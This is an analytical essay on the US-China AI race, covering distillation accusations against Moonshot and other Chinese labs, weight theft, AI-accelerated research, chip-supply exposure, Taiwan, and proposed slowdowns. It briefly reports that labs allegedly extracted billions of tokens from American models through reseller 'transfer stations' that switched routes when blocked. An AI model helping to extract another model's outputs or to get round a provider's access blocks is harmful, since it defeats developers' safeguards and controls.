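Copying helps China stay close to the United States in AI but rarely helps it get ahead. If AI speeds up AI research, the same lag in months could mean a much larger gap in capability. A crisis over Taiwan would slow the growth of American computing power more than China's, although China's wider economy uses more chips for each dollar it spends. American companies could also choose to give up part of their lead by slowing down for safety.

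### Copying through a model's answers

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many requests and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Answers that include the stronger model's reasoning are especially useful, because the developer's model can learn the steps as well as the result. At a hypothetical $25 per million tokens, ten billion tokens of answers would cost $250,000, while building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

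On 22 July 2026, six days after Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a large scale and obtaining restricted Nvidia chips abroad. Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable 5's answers had gone into K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with the White House (Stan, 2026, *White House*).

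*AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quoted a sarcastic reply from Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, who said Fable 5 had become public only 15 days before K3. Fable 5 was first released on 9 June, 37 days before K3. Xian may have counted from a later date because Washington temporarily limited foreign access to Anthropic's best models, a restriction mentioned in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026).

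Neither interval is long enough to build a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from scratch. But a developer can train a model on another model's answers during post-training, and a few weeks may be enough for that. Xian's reply is a good argument against Moonshot having built K3 from Fable 5, though Moonshot could still have used Fable 5 to improve it.

In September the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made broader accusations in a joint advisory. They wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and that Moonshot had used a significant amount of Fable 5 data to train K3. The companies allegedly hid where their requests came from by using resellers known as "transfer stations", and switched automatically to another route when an American company blocked one.

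The agencies list the models that each company copied, but some of the dates don't fit. They say DeepSeek used GPT-5, among others, to train its R1 and V3 models. OpenAI released GPT-5 more than six months after R1, so GPT-5 could have contributed only to later versions.

China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless, described distillation as common practice and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. Chen and Li of the state-run Global Times added that the agencies had provided no evidence. Beijing had already made a similar accusation against US firms in July, as Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026) reported. It also insisted that China's progress was its own, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026).

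Calling distillation normal is closer to defending it than denying it. Several experts Shen quoted also defended the practice, pointing out that nobody holds a copyright on a model's answers. That argument is relevant to whether distillation is theft, but not to whether it shortened China's lag. Shen and Chow write for the South China Morning Post, which belongs to Alibaba, one of the accused companies.

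K3's weak cybersecurity results are some indirect evidence that it was trained on Claude's answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* points out that Anthropic's safety filters block advanced requests about cyberattacks, so a model trained on Claude's answers would learn little about them. As expected, K3 is strong at coding and weak at hacking. But a developer that concentrated on coding could get the same pattern without copying anyone.

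Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, may not fully explain China's progress. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in British cybersecurity tests, and if Anthropic's filters work, Moonshot probably gained most of that skill in some other way. Chinese companies very likely do use distillation, but nobody outside them knows how many months it saves.

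### Why a copier rarely gets ahead

A follower that copies a leader's model by training on its answers can't start until the model is released. If collecting the answers takes one month and training takes two, the copy will arrive at least three months after the original, and by then the leader may have released a better model. The follower also can't copy models that the leader keeps for internal use.

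One partial exception is that a follower can learn from several leaders at once. Suppose one American model scores 90 in coding and 70 in mathematics, and another scores 70 and 90. A Chinese model that reached 95% of the better score in each subject would average 85.5, against 80 for either American model. The American agencies say Chinese companies try to take the best abilities of each model. A follower can also catch up cheaply through distillation and then use its own compute for further training, but any lead would then come from its own research.

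Published research has a similar effect, though it now helps both countries. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) describes a Chinese strategy of "fast following", combined with better algorithms. Some experts thought the United States was at least three years ahead in late 2022, when ChatGPT came out. The leading American companies have since become more secretive, while Chinese developers publish many of their weights and methods. Nearly 200 American start-ups have asked Washington not to cut off access to Chinese open models, according to Chen and Li. China would find it hard to keep a lead based on methods it had published.

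Theft could close the gap faster than distillation or reading papers, because a thief can take a model before its release. Someone who stole the weights, the file of numbers that a model learns in training, would have an equally good model as soon as they could run it. Stealing the training recipe would close the gap more slowly, since the thief would still need the chips to train a model. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, think China could probably steal the recipe for a very advanced American system, and perhaps the weights as well.

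Stealing an American model would only bring China level with the United States. To get ahead, China would have to improve the stolen model faster than the Americans improved the original, with about a seventh of their compute. It would have a much better chance if the Americans had stopped improving theirs.

### AI that speeds up research

AI research consists largely of writing code, running experiments and choosing what to try next, and AI models now do some of each. A better model can therefore help its developer build the next one sooner, a process called recursive self-improvement.

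Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

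METR, a group that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, calculated from this that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7.

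Public test scores also suggest some acceleration. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from 158.6 in early March to 174 on 9 November, or about 23 points a year, compared with the usual 14. If three points of the increase came from revisions to the index, the rate was about 18 points a year. That is 1.3 to 1.6 times the usual pace, but eight months is a short period and AI may not have caused the change.

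In the AI Futures Project's update, every author now expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down, largely because of METR's estimate. The update defines this as the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers, even if they were the best in the world, than do without AI. Before the update, the most bullish author gave only a 50% chance of reaching that point before 2029.

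A forecast that moves so far on one report about one company deserves caution. Three months earlier, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, had said their expectations had barely changed and they felt somewhat more confident in them. Their most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November. Their earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, had instead overestimated the pace of progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 had been about 65% as fast as they had predicted, and later raised that estimate to about 75%.

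### The same lag, a larger gap

When progress accelerates, the gap in capability can grow while the lag in months stays the same. In an invented example, a leader gains 7 points in the first half-year, then 10, 14 and 20, because each model speeds up work on the next. The follower reaches each level six months later, so the gap grows from 7 points to 20.

| Month | Leader's score | Follower's score | Gap | Lag |
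|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 107 | 100 | 7 points | 6 months |
| 12 | 117 | 107 | 10 points | 6 months |
| 18 | 131 | 117 | 14 points | 6 months |
| 24 | 151 | 131 | 20 points | 6 months |

The gap almost triples in 18 months, even though the time lag stays the same. If the American frontier is moving twice as fast as usual, a seven-month lag now represents as much progress as a 14-month lag used to.

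For the lag to grow as well, the follower has to advance more slowly than the leader did at the same level, perhaps because it has fewer chips for running AI researchers and their experiments. If the follower above takes nine months for each step that took the leader six, it reaches 107 points nine months late, 117 points 12 months late and 131 points 15 months late.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* treats the significance of AI self-improvement as the central disagreement in American technology policy. Anthropic and many supporters of strict export controls think the United States has only a short time to use its advantage in compute. Others, including Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, see self-improvement as another step in the normal development of AI. Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement of export controls could double the American compute advantage in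 2027, from six times to 12 times, while a more permissive policy would let it fall to between three and five times by 2030. If AI does most of the research, the United States will have the same advantage in how much research it can do.

### What could stop a lead from compounding

The work that AI doesn't speed up limits how much faster research can go as a whole. If AI does a share p of the work and does it k times as fast as people, then:

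overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

If AI does 80% of the work ten times as fast, research goes only 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did that 80% instantly, research would go only five times as fast, because the remaining 20% would still take people as long as before. Anthropic's figure for August was a 26% share, which would limit research to 1.35 times its original speed. Claude also helps people with work it doesn't lead, so the true effect could be larger.

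Checking is one task that can delay all the others. In October AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarised a study, first reported by Ars Technica, in which AI agents produced more code but not more finished software, because people had to review all the code. The same month, Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* that frontier models could not yet automate AI research and development on Epoch AI's new test, InnovationEval.

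Research may also get harder as the easy discoveries run out. If each step needed twice as much research as the one before, and each new model doubled the speed of research, progress would continue at a constant pace and the lead would not compound.

A shortage of researchers may also matter less in future. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 30 to 170 million frontier-model agents at once. If China had a tenth of those chips and used them all for agents, it could run 3 to 17 million, far more than its 51,000 human researchers. Both countries would then have plenty of researchers, and the chips needed for experiments could become the main limit. That would still favour the United States, but adding more AI researchers might not help it much.

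Rivals can also use the leader's tools. The American agencies say MiniMax used Anthropic's Claude Code for its own software development, so American AI may already be speeding up research in China. Chinese models can do some of this work too. In *Import AI 465*, Clark describes how Moonshot's K3 wrote a compiler, which turns code into instructions for AI chips, and designed a small chip in 48 hours without help. Moonshot didn't say it had used the compiler or the chip to build its models.

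Automated research will probably make each month of the American lead more valuable. Whether it also lengthens the lead depends on how much of the research AI can do and how quickly its methods spread.

### An interruption to chip supply

In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that China was 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in semiconductor supply. Chipmakers received $15.20 of every $1,000 of China's final demand (what households, governments and investors buy), compared with $5.70 of every $1,000 of America's.

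Epoch AI calculated this from input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. Suppose a $500 phone contains $50 of chips that its maker bought directly and a screen that needed another $10 of chips. Its total chip content is $60, or $120 per $1,000 of phones. The tables let an analyst do the same for everything a country buys, by following purchases back through all the suppliers. In matrix form, the standard calculation is:

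x = (I − A)⁻¹ y

Here y is final demand for each product, A shows how much of each input an industry needs for a dollar of output, I is the identity matrix and x is the total output required. The row for semiconductors gives the amount that goes to chipmakers.

If every chip doubled in price, and if producers passed on the full cost and buyers did not change their purchases, prices would rise by about 1.5% in China and 0.6% in the United States. A shortage could do much more damage, since a carmaker that lacks one cheap chip may be unable to finish a car.

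The estimate covers all semiconductors, including those in phones and washing machines, and uses data from 2022, before most of the growth in AI data centres. The gap has probably shrunk since then. To match China's figure, the United States would have to spend another $9.50 on chips per $1,000 of final demand, or about $285 billion a year given final demand of roughly $30 trillion. At the price per unit of compute in the Supermicro smuggling case, a 78% share of Nvidia's expected output for 2026 would cost about $320 billion. That price includes servers as well as chips, so the total is only a rough guide.

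### A crisis over Taiwan

For advanced AI chips, the United States has more to lose from a Taiwan crisis than China does. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* notes that Nvidia's next system, Vera Rubin, relies on 150 partners in Taiwan. OpenAI also uses the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make its first in-house chip. Chinese regulators, by contrast, are considering a rule that would stop companies such as Huawei and Alibaba from having their chips made abroad.

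At the end of 2025 the United States had about 14.4 million H100-equivalents and China about 1.9 million, a ratio of 7.6 to 1. At the recent growth rate, the United States would add 23 million in a year. If Taiwan's output stopped for that year and other producers supplied a tenth of the usual amount, it would add 2.3 million. If China meanwhile added only the 880,000 that Epoch AI expects from Huawei in 2026, the ratio would fall to about 6 to 1.

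The American advantage in compute would shrink by about a fifth but remain large. China might also do worse than this, because Huawei needs memory and equipment that a war or sanctions could cut off. A long crisis would threaten the American lead more, since China could keep building up its own factories while the United States waited for new ones. President Trump expects the United States to make half of the world's chips by 2029, but the Council on Foreign Relations doubts that new American plants will make a difference soon enough.

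China can also interrupt supplies without a conflict over Taiwan. It provides more than 5% of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers use and has about 90% of the rare earths that chipmaking requires, according to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026). The 5% figure could understate China's leverage, because a factory may have no quick substitute for a particular material. The American Enterprise Institute's *No Gas, No Chips* (2026) argues that American self-sufficiency is unrealistic, but that reserves and approved second suppliers could greatly reduce that leverage.

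Energy is another weak point. In April 2026, during the war in Iran, Epoch AI judged that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow the expansion of data centres and disrupt investment from the Gulf, but probably wouldn't derail the growth of compute.

### Models that stay inside the company

American companies could also hold back their own models. In November Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some staff wanted to stop training, and others were debating whether to use future frontier models only internally. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back.

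The American lead looks smaller than it is when American companies delay releasing their models. If they start waiting three months longer before each release and Chinese companies don't, the gap between released models shrinks by three months, although the gap between internal models stays the same.

If an American developer keeps a model internal, the US lead in internal models might grow, because Chinese companies couldn't distill the model but its developer could still use it for research. But customers and network defenders couldn't use it, and Anthropic pointed out that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

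Allies can lose access too. The temporary American restrictions applied to foreign users generally, not only those in China. In September, according to Chen and Li, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had declined to give Britain's AI Security Institute its latest model for testing before release. Holding models back could therefore widen the American lead over allies in the models each can use.

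### A deliberate slowdown

Slowing down research reduces the lead more than delaying a release does. In September, Anthropic's chief executive called for companies to improve their models more slowly, so that work on preventing risks could keep up (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). Leaders of OpenAI and other companies also made commitments, which experts assessed in the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation and listed steps Anthropic had taken voluntarily.

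The cost to the American lead depends on how fast China moves in the meantime:

lead after t months = L − t × (c − a)

L is the starting lead in months of ordinary progress, and a and c are the American and Chinese paces as fractions of the ordinary pace. If the United States starts eight months ahead and works at half speed while China continues at full speed, the lead falls to two months after a year and disappears after 16 months. If China also slows, to three-quarters speed, because it has less to copy, the lead after a year is five months.

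A slowdown could substantially reduce the American lead only if all the leading American companies slowed down. In the first half of 2026, new American records on Epoch AI's index came four to seven weeks apart, from more than one company. If Anthropic slowed down alone, its American rivals would probably develop the most capable models instead, and the national lead would hardly change.

Critics such as Leavy (2026, *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*) think a slowdown would waste the lead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this". The argument against a slowdown is strongest if automated research makes leads compound, because a few months given up now could be very hard to win back. The United States also has no reliable way to see how fast Chinese companies are working on unreleased models.

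Supporters of a slowdown answer that a lead is useful partly because it gives the leader time to be careful. Lifland and colleagues say companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher safe, and that using an unsafe one to build its successors would be extremely dangerous. They want an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. The risk of theft also strengthens their case, because racing to build a system gains the United States little if China can steal it soon afterwards.

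Much of this disagreement is about how far China's progress depends on America's. If Chinese companies advance mainly by copying, they would slow down when American companies did, and the United States would lose little of its lead by pausing. If they advance mainly through their own research, they could pass the United States during a long pause. They have done both so far, so a short slowdown is much safer for the United States than an open-ended one. According to Rhodium Group, people who take Anthropic's warnings seriously tend to conclude that the United States can safely slow down only if it slows China too, which leads them to support tighter controls on chips.

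Politics could slow the United States down even without a decision about safety. The Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026, amid growing opposition to new data centres. *Why US midterm sweep could cost China's AI exports* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that Bloomberg Economics thought China could lose more economically from slower construction than it gained strategically, because hardware exports for American data centres were supporting Chinese growth. China might therefore narrow the gap in compute but end up poorer.

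### Agreements between Washington and Beijing

An agreement between the United States and China could slow AI development in both countries. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 that AI safety measures were important. After their September summit, the United States announced a regular dialogue and a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to Axios. In November Trump said they had agreed in Shenzhen on the need for "joint guardrails", without giving details. Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements.

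None of these announcements limited the training or release of models, so they have probably had little effect on the American lead. The incident channel could still help if it made each side less afraid that the other was hiding something dangerous.

A limit that actually slowed both countries equally would preserve the gap in capability, but the follower would take longer to reach the leader's present level. A follower that is 8 points behind and gains 14 points a year needs about seven months to reach that level. At half that speed, it needs almost 14. China would therefore have reason to ask for something in return, such as easier access to American chips.
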